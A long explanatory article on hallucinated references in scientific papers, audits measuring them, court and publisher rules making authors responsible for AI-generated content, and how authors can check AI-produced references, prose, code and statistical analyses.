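One mistake was in how the program recognised DOIs. Extracting text from a PDF often loses the spaces between words, so a DOI could run into whatever followed it. The program's search pattern allowed letters, colons and slashes after a valid DOI, so it would read the DOI and the start of the next web address as a single DOI. Because that DOI did not exist, the program labelled it a hallucination. Of the 154 references in this category, 116 had extra text attached to the DOI and 33 had a DOI that was cut short.

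The extraction also failed completely for 16 of the 50 papers, which contained a third of all the references, so the results İlter reported for 50 papers were based on 34. The original preprint said that the surveys spanned 16 months and that the error rate had held steady, but they actually spanned four and a half months. Some of the statistics for individual papers could not be reproduced from the saved data.

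For the second audit, İlter took the reference lists from the papers' arXiv source files rather than from PDFs, which gave 9,281 references from all 50 papers. Software looked up each reference in four systems and verified 93.1% of them. A failed search no longer counted as evidence that a work did not exist. A further 326 doubtful references went to manual review, in which an AI assistant prepared verdicts and İlter reviewed them. Most were real works, blog posts or technical reports. Of the 9,012 references that could be checked, 13 were fabricated, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

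İlter also traced the 939 "phantom" references in the first version. The new method easily verified 652 of them as real works. Another 208 matched no reference and were probably scraps of tables and captions. The first audit had flagged none of the 13 fabricated references, nine of which were in papers it had failed to read.

Nine of the 13 mix details of real publications. One cites a real paper, ContrastiveMix, with the wrong authors and subtitle. Another has the correct arXiv number for a well-known paper, but the listed authors are invented and "with GPT-4" has been added to the title. A program that checks only whether the number works would accept it. No second person checked İlter's verdicts, and 280 of the 326 rest on automatically found records and general knowledge rather than a separate search. Even if all four references that İlter could not resolve were fabricated, the rate would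 be only 0.19%.

This correction weakens some of the other audits more than others. Zhao and colleagues also read PDFs for arXiv papers without usable source files, but broken text was a problem in 2021 too, so subtracting their baseline removes most of its effect. Sakai and colleagues checked the suspicious references by hand. Audits that report raw software output are much more doubtful. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. The most lenient still flagged 20 good references and missed 15 faulty ones.

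The rate per survey can also be much higher than the rate per reference, because surveys have very long reference lists. The 13 fabrications İlter found were in four of the 50 surveys, or 8%.

### Which authors and fields

Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates in the social sciences and computer science, where researchers also use LLMs heavily for writing. Within language technology, Sakai and colleagues found relatively high shares in work on AI agents, on making LLMs more efficient, and on languages with little data. In medicine, CIDRAP reports 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Topaz explained to National Business Daily that reviews have longer reference lists and that researchers most often use AI to summarise literature. Clinical guidelines draw on reviews, so errors in reviews can affect how doctors treat patients.

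Less experienced researchers cite non-existent works more often. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing such references with others from the same field and time. In the papers with non-existent references, the last-named author, often the senior one, had 62% fewer pre-2023 publications on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Newcomers know the literature less well, so they are less likely to notice that a title is invented. Solo authors and small teams also cited non-existent works at higher rates than large teams. This may be because they have fewer people who might notice a false reference, though people who work alone may also rely more on AI.

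The audits mostly found a few suspect references in each of many papers, which is harder to deal with than a few careless people producing wholly fake reference lists. In the Lancet audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1 points. Two of İlter's survey papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications, but his sample of 50 papers is too small to outweigh evidence from millions. The usual case seems to be an author who takes some references from an LLM, most of them good, and doesn't check every one.

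### Moderation and peer review

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before posting them. They don't set out to check reference lists, but they do turn away many of the worst papers. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that 2.2% of the references in them were hallucinated by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. arXiv accepts so many more papers than it rejects, however, that an estimated 78.8% of non-existent citations still pass moderation.

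The same team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the journal version. The top tenth of biomedical journals by impact did noticeably better than others and the bottom tenth did worse, but there was no clear trend among the journals in between.

Conference reviewers also miss hallucinations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* reports that more than 50 were found in submissions to ICLR 2026, some of them in papers that reviewers had scored 8 out of 10. In 2026, ACL began checking the final versions of accepted papers and, according to Badalova and Mayr, found more than 100 that cited non-existent literature.

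Reviewers have little chance of spotting these references by eye. The fabricated ones in the Lancet audit fitted the paper's topic, named real researchers and had believable dates. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated and credited to real urologists. In a Nature article excerpted by Longreads (2026), Joe Shockman, who runs the company Grounded AI, calls such references "Frankenstein" citations because they combine parts of genuine ones. Sakai and colleagues think that only a reader who knows the cited work well would notice, and reviewers often have many papers to review on unfamiliar subjects. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the team flagged were still in the literature without a correction.

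### Fabrications with other causes

Topaz's team found signs that some of these references came from paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to people who want publications, rather than from authors pasting in chatbot text. The same two researchers were core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria, with 15 fabricated references in total. A paper mill may well use an LLM, but buying a manuscript is much worse than failing to check its references.

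Authors also copy false references from each other and from databases. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, found one non-existent work cited in papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google Scholar can create an entry for a work just because somebody has cited it, and the next author may take that entry as proof that the work exists. Sakai and colleagues found an invented ACL 2024 paper listed there, with real papers citing it. They conclude that a hallucinated reference doesn't prove that the citing author used AI, and that it should not lead to an automatic penalty.

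The cause of a false reference matters more for deciding how much to blame an author than for deciding whether the author checked it. Neither someone who copied it from Google Scholar nor someone who copied it from a chatbot opened the cited work. In one case described by Retraction Watch, 12 of the 14 references in an article in a Springer Nature journal did not exist. The author said the references had been submitted in error and sent a replacement list, which contained more non-existent sources.

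### Unchecked papers with real references

The audits can't show how many authors fail to check AI output, because any estimate depends on how often LLMs invent references. If authors leave whatever an LLM gives them untouched, arXiv's excess of 0.39% would mean that about 2% of all its references came from an LLM and went unchecked if the LLM invents one reference in five, or almost 20% if it invents one in fifty.

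AI models fabricate citations much less often than they used to. In 2023, researchers who asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely fabricate citations, though some other models still do. Most of the papers in the published audits predate these models, so later audits may well find fewer fake citations. That would not mean that authors had become more careful, because an author who pastes in ten references without opening any of them has neglected the same duty whether or not all ten exist.

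Citations of real works can also contain errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search, the newest of them from early 2026, for the bibliographic entries of 931 real papers. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field, and the models did much worse on recent papers than on famous ones. An author can fix these errors by comparing the entry with the publisher's page. None of these audits tested whether a work supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues believe that authors cite real works for claims the works don't support more often than they cite invented works, but researchers are still developing reliable ways to detect such miscitations.

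## Why state a rule that already applied?

arXiv presented its clause on author responsibility as a reminder, and the European Commission described its recommendations as a translation of existing expectations. If both are right, authors had the same duties the day before as the day after. Critics of such rules therefore call them redundant.

### The redundancy argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

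1. Authors already answered for everything they signed.
2. AI-generated content in a paper is something they signed.
3. So a sentence saying that authors answer for AI-generated content adds no duty.

Sole authors already answered for their whole paper under any of the older rules, but whether co-authors did depended on which rule applied. arXiv's clause is stricter than the APS guidelines, so a physicist who only supplied crystals has a new duty under its "reminder" to answer for the whole paper.

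The older rules also left open how much checking AI output needs. They let authors rely on colleagues they had good reason to trust, but authors have much less reason to trust an LLM, which has no professional reputation to lose. Elsevier's instruction to check every source an AI tool supplies settles a point that a careful reader of the older rules could have got wrong. The older rules were clearer that, after publication, the person who had put a sentence in the paper always had to answer readers' questions about it.

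The second premise, that authors signed the AI-generated content too, is stronger, even when they don't know the content is there. *Comment in Response to Notice of Proposed Amendment* (2024), by the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, describes how this can happen when one lawyer puts an AI-written answer from a research database into an internal memo and a colleague copies it into a brief. A professor can sign a postdoc's AI-generated paragraphs in the same way. The professor can't disclose AI use that the postdoc never mentioned, but would have to answer for a false sentence in those paragraphs whoever or whatever wrote it.

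AI can also affect a paper without contributing any text to it. Suppose a chemist asks an LLM which earlier studies matter, cites the ones it lists, and so misses a study that contradicts the chemist's result. The chemist is responsible for the omission, because authors have to survey the prior work in their area. That responsibility follows from the general duty, but a clause about AI-generated content would not obviously cover the omission.

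For the author who used the tool, the argument is nearly right, and a new sentence adds little beyond some detail about checking. But the sentence can still be useful. A lease that makes tenants pay for any damage already covers damage by a visitor's dog, but a landlord who adds a line about dogs will have fewer disputes. In *The Human Guarantee*, an open letter from early-career geoscientists, Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) accept that the duty is old. They write that the most urgent need is to make "existing authorship responsibilities effective" now that AI has made it faster to produce papers.

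### The same dispute in US courts

American courts have faced the same choice, and lawyers put their arguments on record. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a federal district court certifies, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the document's legal contentions.

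An existing rule was enough for the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first federal case about AI hallucinations in a filing. The lawyers had used ChatGPT to draft their papers and cited nine cases that did not exist. According to Rodriguez (2026) in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, the judge sanctioned them under Rule 11 for failing to check the cases and for trying to hide where they came from.

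Some judges still wanted a separate statement about AI. One judge's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certificate. If they used AI, each must certify that a person checked the generated language and that the citations refer to real cases. Under the order, all filings remain subject to Rule 11. In the Northern District of Texas, lawyers must disclose the use of generative AI on a brief's first page, according to Yeary (2026). Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that judges in western North Carolina went further and required lawyers to certify that they had not used AI to help prepare a brief. A certificate from Florida's 15th Judicial Circuit closely resembled a publisher's template. The filer named the program, certified that they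 had verified the facts and citations, and accepted "full responsibility for the contents".

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring a certificate with every brief. Lawyers would have had to certify either that they had drafted the brief without generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy. More than a dozen attorneys and a federal judge objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024).

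The Institute for Justice made nearly the same argument, saying the certificate was redundant because Rule 11 already covered district courts, and appeals courts could discipline lawyers and penalise frivolous appeals under their own rules. It also thought the certificate would do harm. It imagined one lawyer who has ChatGPT draft a whole motion and another who writes the motion and asks ChatGPT to make one section clearer. Both would have to make the same admission. The second lawyer, afraid of seeming as careless as the first, might stop using a helpful tool or might lie, since such editing is almost impossible to detect. A commentary in the Texas Lawbook said certificates could lead to "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes about the certificate instead of the case.

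The Fifth Circuit dropped the proposed rule in June 2024. In the same paragraph of its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers to check their filings for truthfulness and accuracy "as the rules already require", and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called the decision a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. Another judge, Gabriel Fuentes, withdrew his own AI order because he considered it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome.

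Invented cases kept appearing in court filings. Rodriguez concludes that Rule 11 as it stands has failed to deter lawyers, and blames inconsistent enforcement. Fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, and some judges imposed no sanction. Jessica Gunder, a law professor whom Rodriguez cites, points to gaps in the rule itself. The rule does not apply to discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, and its safe-harbour provision lets lawyers withdraw a filing before their opponents can seek sanctions. Repeating the rule would not close these gaps, but they are a reason to amend it. Raymond Brescia, another law professor, defends advance disclosure rules as a complement to later sanctions, because some of the worst harm happens before a judge can punish anyone.

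The Supreme Court of Florida restated the duty without asking about AI. Several of the state's lower courts had issued AI orders with differing requirements. *In re* (2026) amended the general rule on signatures so that everyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". It also barred lower courts from requiring their own AI disclosures or certificates. This answers most of the Institute for Justice's complaints. Careful lawyers don't have to disclose using AI, nobody has to define generative AI, and a lawyer who unknowingly signs a colleague's generated text has vouched only for the citations, which anyone can check.

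The next day Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville, asked the federal rules committee to add the same words to Rule 11. Barksdale (2026), in *Rules Suggestion*, wanted to prevent more standing orders from judges who see a gap in the rule. There is a small gap, because Rule 11 covers contentions and a lawyer can cite an invented case for a correct statement of the law. Many judges already treat such a citation as a clear violation, so the amendment would mostly confirm what they do.

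A court that means only to restate a duty can make it stricter by leaving out a qualification. Barksdale's version would require a lawyer to certify only what they believe after a reasonable inquiry, because that qualification covers everything in Rule 11's list. Florida's rule has a similar qualification for the grounds of a filing but not for its citations, so a lawyer who checked the citations carefully and was still fooled would have made a false representation.

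The Tenth Circuit, an appeals court in Denver, decided in November 2026 to adopt a verification rule, which the Fifth had declined to do. From January 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations, according to Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026). The court could already punish people without the rule. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), it upheld a ruling against a woman who represented herself and, in the alternative, dismissed her appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI. The court's clerk told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings but that the court kept seeing unchecked AI material, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The new rule does spell out further penalties,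 such as treating the affected argument as waived.

Baker Botts reports that judges in the Alexandria division of Virginia's eastern federal district plan no AI orders, but that lawyers who cite invented cases there should expect sanctions. The courts in Alexandria and Denver agree on the duty and on punishing breaches of it, but disagree on whether lawyers should have to sign something first. The number of cases involving hallucinated citations fell worldwide in 2026. Damien Charlotin, who tracks them, attributes the decline to greater awareness and better LLMs, so it doesn't settle whether a signature is needed.

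### Ruling out an excuse

An author whose paper contains an invented reference may blame the chatbot. A responsibility statement rules out this excuse in advance. *The Responsibility of Authorship in the AI Era*, a commentary by a cardiac imaging specialist, explains that a fabricated reference is the same whether it came from ChatGPT, a careless researcher or an exhausted junior doctor (Cademartiri, 2026).

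Some judges spared lawyers who had unwittingly cited invented cases, so without a stated rule some editors might have accepted the same excuse from authors. ICMJE added its accountability condition to stop a similar excuse, in which authors blamed their colleagues. Even if every editor would have rejected such excuses anyway, a stated rule saves time, because an editor can quote it instead of arguing from first principles. arXiv's computer science chair has used arXiv's clause in this way.

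The statement should not rule out leniency when an AI tool causes an error despite the author's reasonable care. An author who is fooled despite checking, as Maxim Topaz was, may not deserve a penalty, but still has to correct the paper and explain the error. Blaming the tool never excuses an author from answering a reader's question.

### Permission with a condition

A responsibility statement also gives editors an alternative to banning AI. The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* relies on it heavily. According to Cademartiri, the journal treats AI used for writing as a tool that authors need not disclose, and AI used to conduct research as a method that they must report. Cademartiri agrees, partly because it is almost impossible to draw a consistent line between minor editing and substantial rewriting. Disclosure also labels researchers who need help with English, but not native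 speakers who have the same advantage. On this view, authors should be judged on whether they understand the science, have verified the claims and references, and take responsibility for every word.

Authors are responsible for a paper whether or not they agree to be, but a journal that makes responsibility a condition of using AI does more than permit AI, because authors can fail to do the checking that responsibility requires. The condition is also easier to enforce than a ban. To enforce a ban, an editor has to show that a machine wrote the text, which is often impossible. Under this condition, the editor only has to show that the content is wrong.

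The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, has a more basic objection. Its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) makes not using generative AI the default and requires anyone who wants to use it to justify doing so. Among other things, the Lab asks its researchers how using the tool would affect their "ability to be accountable" for their own work. It strongly questions using AI to generate hypotheses or synthesise insights, but is more open to generated code if the researcher has set the design. Editors who permit AI on condition of responsibility assume that authors can use it and still answer for the work. That assumption is safe for help with grammar but much less safe when an author asks for a synthesis of a literature they have not read, so permitting that use needs more justification than a sentence about responsibility.

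### Telling people what they are agreeing to

Punishing people heavily under a general rule is unfair if they could not have foreseen how it would apply. Florida's justices took some care over this in their amended rule, which lists the possible sanctions, from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, and requires judges to give the signer notice and a hearing first. The court said it included the list to avoid uncertainty about powers judges already had.

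Scientists already know that inventing references is wrong, and the Tenth Circuit dismissed an appeal over AI misuse without having an AI rule. But people can't easily foresee the penalty. A researcher may expect a journal to correct a false reference and be surprised by a one-year ban. Most responsibility statements give poor notice of the penalty because they assign authors "full responsibility" without saying what happens if they fall short. arXiv's clause, for example, names no penalty.

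Newcomers need to be told about the duty itself. They cite non-existent works more often than experienced authors do, and even established academics, such as those interviewed in Newcastle, have known little about authorship rules. The federal court for eastern Texas likewise first addressed its AI rule only to litigants without a lawyer, then extended it to everyone in October 2025. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* explains that licensed attorneys were also relying on AI, and that the court had seen a growing number of filings with unverified AI output.

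Lawyers know that they must check their citations and some still did not, so restating the duty alone may do little. The lawyers in *Mata* had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases, and a bare statement of responsibility would not have helped them. A statement that mentions incorrect references, as arXiv's does, reminds authors of the duty and also warns them about the tool.

Co-authors may know their duty and the tool but not know that anyone used it. The Colorado order addresses this by requiring everyone who drafted the filing to sign the certificate, which gives each of them a reason to ask the others what they did. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that, in a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over invented authorities in a brief but fined only two. The third, the local counsel,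 had received the brief at the last minute and found out about the AI use too late, but still took responsibility for the errors.

Like the local counsel, scientific co-authors often have a deadline that evening and a draft they have barely seen. A responsibility statement helps them only if they read it before submission, and they may never see it if one author fills in the submission form for everyone.

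### A substitute for the effort of writing

Writing a paragraph used to require some thought about its subject. If a paper clearly explained why a geological fault slipped, a reader could assume that one of its authors had spent at least an hour or so thinking about faults. LLMs have made this assumption unsafe. Zaccagnino and colleagues note that generative AI can quickly connect diverse observations into a plausible, self-consistent story with no tested physical basis, and that it produces such content much faster than researchers can check it. They call the result a "separation of authorship from responsibility". A responsibility statement replaces the lost assurance with an explicit promise that someone vouches for the text, even if no person wrote it.

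The effort of writing a paper never gave readers strong assurance about its contents. Plagiarists copied paragraphs without thinking about them, hired writers drafted papers for busy doctors, and Jan Hendrik Schön thought hard about results he had made up. Still, effort is difficult to fake, so readers could learn something about the author from it. A signed responsibility statement doesn't help them tell careful authors from careless ones, because both can sign it just as easily.

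A promise can also be useful because it gives readers someone to hold responsible. This works only if somebody finds the errors and there are consequences when they do. Even then, readers are worse off than before, because they have a remedy afterwards instead of some assurance while they read.

Authors can restore more of what readers lost by describing their checks. When AI use affects the science, Zaccagnino and colleagues want authors to name the tools and versions, explain what they were for and say how they checked the output. A sentence such as "two of us recalculated the slip rates by hand from the field measurements" is true only if the authors did that work, and other people can test it. Zaccagnino and colleagues also want candidates for degrees and academic posts to explain and defend their work aloud, which tests their understanding directly.

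### What critics fear

A statement of responsibility can become a formality. *AI Policy*, from the Amsterdam scholarly publisher John Benjamins, contains a typical template with blanks for the name of the tool and the reason for using it, followed by a prewritten statement that the authors performed "thorough quality control" and maintain full responsibility. Authors have to think about the easy parts, the tool and their reason for using it, but not about the more important claim that they checked the output. Cademartiri dismisses disclosure of AI writing as "another checkbox", and a responsibility statement on a submission form can become one too. A blank for how the authors checked the output would make the template harder to complete without thinking.

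Responsibility statements may also put too much blame on individuals. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system over which the operator had limited control. Elish calls the operator a moral crumple zone because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

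One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps supplying cooling water, which made the accident much worse. They were misled because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. Newspapers still attributed the accident mainly to human error.

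Something similar could happen with papers. A company may sell a tool that invents references, and a publisher may charge a fee for an article without looking up its references, but only the author has signed anything. The comparison is weak where authors have real control. The operators could not see the water level, but an author chose to use the tool and can open a cited paper in a minute or two. The comparison is stronger for a doctoral student whose supervisor expects twice as many papers because AI has made writing faster, or for a co-author who never learned that a colleague had used AI.

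Zaccagnino and colleagues, who are closer to the student's position, agree that authors remain accountable, but they also ask institutions to protect time for checking and training. They want reviewers to have compensation, career credit and time in their workload, and they suggest that journals offer authors help with checking references. These proposals are consistent with full author responsibility, because an author's responsibility doesn't reduce a publisher's duty to run a competent review. But publishers write the statements, and they have little reason to mention their own duties in them. The European Commission's guidelines also hold researchers' institutions accountable, which shows that the wording can cover more than the author.

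Finally, a publisher may state the rule because authors might think that a declaration makes their conduct acceptable. John Benjamins' policy, updated on 26 November 2026, lists faking results, manipulating images and plagiarism as unethical however the authors used AI, and adds that "Statements or disclosures do not change this". An author who uses an LLM to invent control measurements and reports them as real has still faked data, even after naming the LLM in the declaration and accepting full responsibility.

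A rule that singles out AI-generated content also carries a risk that lawyers call negative implication, since someone may infer that authors are less responsible for everything else. Florida's justices guarded against such an inference by denying in their commentary that the new sanctions clause implied anything about their courts' other powers. arXiv's clause leaves little room for the inference because it covers everything in a paper.

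## What must authors do before they can answer for AI-generated content?

Before signing a statement of full responsibility, authors have to check that AI-generated content is right and understand it well enough to explain why it is right. For example, if a reader asks why a paper used one statistical test rather than another, they need to be able to justify the choice without relying on the fact that an LLM recommended it.

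### Authorial warrant and the editors' tests

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, defines authorial warrant as a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend the claims in their own part of a paper. Without it, Mirończuk argues, an author is responsible in name only, since an editor can still hold them to account but they have no reasons to give. To pass the practical test, an author must be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim without treating AI output as sufficient justification. For example, an author would pass by saying, "The model suggested a paired test, and it fits because we measured each patient twice."

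Formatting and language editing are usually routine delegation. Delegation becomes cognitive when an author uses the output to decide what to claim or how to support it. Suppose a researcher asks an LLM for 30 papers on a topic. If the researcher reads and judges each one and also searches for others, the delegation is routine. If the researcher treats the 30 papers as the whole literature, the delegation is cognitive, because the LLM's selection determines which evidence counts. Mirończuk accepts cognitive delegation as long as the author evaluates the output in a way that suits the task.

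On Mirończuk's account, contributors need warrant only for their own claims. This develops an option raised by Levy (2024), who denies in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* that scientific authorship requires anyone to be answerable for a whole paper. Mirończuk's approach is more realistic than arXiv's clause, which makes each author responsible for everything, but the two can be combined. Every claim needs at least one author with warrant for it, and the other authors need to know who that is.

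An author can be justified in making a claim that turns out to be false. Zaccagnino and colleagues point out that authorship can't guarantee that every conclusion will remain correct.

Journal editors on a panel at a statistics conference in August 2026 used similar tests. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman et al., 2026) reports that they considered more than the amount of generated text. They also asked whether the named authors understood the work, had verified its contents, had made an identifiable intellectual contribution and could answer for every claim. Verification adds something to warrant, because an author can follow an argument without checking its numbers. Requiring a contribution is more about credit. Someone who studied an AI-written paper until they could defend every line could answer for it, but would have done little to earn authorship.

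The panelists disagreed about how much humans must contribute. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the Annals of Statistics, had reservations about using AI to generate research ideas. Jun Yan, co-editor of the Journal of Data Science, would allow AI to help with ideas, code and proofs.

Paul Albert, an editor at Statistics in Medicine, described postdoctoral researchers who brought back plausible material from an AI tool but could not explain it when questioned. Wang, another editor, had seen the same problem among doctoral students. Authors can question each other in this way before they submit, without an AI tool to consult. Mirończuk also recommends live questioning but notes that nobody has yet tested how well it measures warrant.

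*AI and authorship* (2026) tells authors to verify "citations, quotations, data, code, statistical claims, interpretations, and conclusions". The checks depend on the kind of content, and some take much more work than others.

### References

Authors must check more of a reference than its title. *Testing Our Foundations* identified 30 hallucinated references in computing-education papers, and 17 of them combined a real title with the wrong authors, venue or year. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a better standard in *CiteAudit*, a collection of real and false references for testing reference-checking tools. They accept a reference only if its title, authors, venue, year and identifier all agree with a reliable record, allowing for small differences such as the format of a name.

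Software doesn't remove much of the work of checking references. GPTZero's checker missed 28% of the false references in the CiteAudit collection. The most sensitive tool that Badalova and Mayr tested flagged so many good references that an author using it would still have to check about two-thirds of the list by hand.

A real work may also fail to support the sentence that cites it. Authors made this mistake long before LLMs. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, found 46 studies of such errors, covering 32,000 quotations and references. Authors can detect the problem only by reading the relevant passage. If opening a work and comparing its details with the reference takes two minutes, 50 references take under two hours. Finding the supporting passages takes much longer, unless the author has already read the works.

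A busy author may prefer to check a sample. Suppose that two of a paper's 50 references are invented and the author checks 10 at random. The sample misses both only if both are among the 40 unchecked references. The chance of that is 40/50 for one of them and then 39/49 for the other, so the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (40 × 39)/(50 × 49) ≈ 36%

If two of a paper's 50 references are invented, an author who checks 25 at random has a 1 − (25 × 24)/(50 × 49), or about 76%, chance of finding at least one of them. To reach 95%, the author would have to check 39. If only one reference is invented, checking 10 finds it just 20% of the time. These cases are realistic, since most of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two fabricated references.

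Finding no errors in a random sample of references is weak evidence that the whole list is sound or that its authors took care. If a list contains two invented references, checking 10 references at random will miss both 64% of the time. If half of all such lists contained two invented references and the other half contained none, a list that passed a check of 10 would still have a 39% chance of containing two, and a list that passed a check of 25 would have a 20% chance.

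Sampling works better when many references are invented. If 25 of the 50 were invented, a sample of 10 would almost certainly include at least one. Sampling can therefore help an editor screen submissions for fake reference lists, but an author's job is to remove every false reference. An author who has recorded where each reference came from can save effort by checking only those an LLM supplied. If an LLM supplied 12 of the 50 and the authors took the rest from papers they had read, checking those 12 will catch both invented ones.

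### Prose and translation

When an LLM edits a paragraph, it can change the meaning. "Patients who took the drug had fewer strokes" may become "the drug reduced strokes", which presents a correlation as a cause. Checking the numbers won't catch this, because they haven't changed. Authors have to compare the two versions sentence by sentence, which takes perhaps a few minutes a page. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* (2026) discloses a way to limit the risk. The author's prompts asked only for edits such as clearer wording and prohibited new claims, examples and citations, and the author reviewed each rephrasing for meaning before accepting it.

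When an LLM generates new prose, the author has no earlier version to compare it with. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, imagine two ways of writing a paper's related work section. In one, the author reads the papers, writes notes on them, has an LLM organise the notes and checks the result against the papers. In the other, the author asks an LLM for a complete section and barely reviews it. Binkyte and colleagues want authors to save their prompts and outputs for others to inspect, and they treat this documentation as part of what makes the first approach legitimate. But authors who take that approach can answer readers' questions mainly because they have read the papers, and saving prompts and outputs is no substitute for that reading.

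Translation is harder to check because the author may not read the target language well enough to notice that "may cause" has become "causes". Having an LLM translate the text back will reveal some errors, but the second translation can also hide a mistake in the first. It is much safer to follow Elsevier's advice and use someone who knows both languages and the science. That means asking a colleague to spend several hours on it or paying someone, and the researchers who most need the translation may be least able to do either.

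### Code

A program can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested 15 models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. They also tested six of the models in two agent setups that could run and revise their code. With the better setup, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of solving it all three times. A scientist who asks only once can't tell whether they got one of the wrong attempts.

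The agents' own tests often missed the errors. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 wrong programs that agents had checked before submitting. In 73.1% of cases the tests did not cover enough situations, and in 70.3% the agent relied on generic consistency checks. In 28.5% the tests shared an error with the program. For example, if an agent misreads which direction of force counts as positive, it can repeat the mistake in both the program and the test, and the program will pass.

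Passing every test is weak evidence that a program is correct when the agent that wrote the program also wrote the tests. In an exploratory setup where one agent wrote the code and another tested it, the chance of three successes in three attempts rose to 88.8%. Authors can make the check more independent by testing the program on a problem whose answer they already know, such as one with an exact mathematical solution.

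Code that faithfully follows a published method can still be wrong. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that programmed a published model of how a material traps tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The original paper had left out a term, the agent left it out too, and the program overestimated the amount of trapped tritium. Critical human review and extensive testing exposed the omission, which automated checks alone did not catch. A human programmer could have copied the same mistake, but the authors still needed someone who knew the physics.

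Scientists disagree about how much of the AI-generated code an author must understand. In *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, Auslander (2026) tells computational biologists to verify every line and proposes that they use generated code only if they could have developed the underlying algorithm without AI. Auslander allows code that is technically more sophisticated than they could have written, as long as they can verify it. Mirończuk explicitly does not require authors to be able to produce the result from scratch.

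A biologist might understand what a clustering method does, know why it suits the data and have tested the program on cells of known types, but be unable to devise the algorithm. That biologist would meet Mirończuk's standard but not Auslander's. Scientists have long used statistical packages whose algorithms they could not have invented, which supports Mirończuk's standard. But thousands of people have used those packages and reported faults, whereas a program that an LLM has just written has had only one user. Auslander's stricter rule makes more sense for new code that nobody else will test, especially if the paper's main result depends on it.

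### Data analysis and images

A data analysis can contain errors even when every calculation is right. Auslander warns against letting an LLM choose the statistical test, because the LLM makes it easy to try one analysis after another until something looks significant. If a treatment has no effect, each test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive in twenty independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real figure is usually lower because analyses of the same data overlap. Recalculating the published result would not reveal the problem.

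Researchers can prevent this by choosing the test before they see the data, which takes little time but removes some flexibility. If they explore several analyses, they should say so. An audience member at the editors' panel had consulted many AI models in about a hundred interactions and could no longer reconstruct each one. Albert advised reporting just that broad pattern. Mark Glickman, who chaired the panel, added that choosing among the outputs of several models can affect the statistical conclusions.

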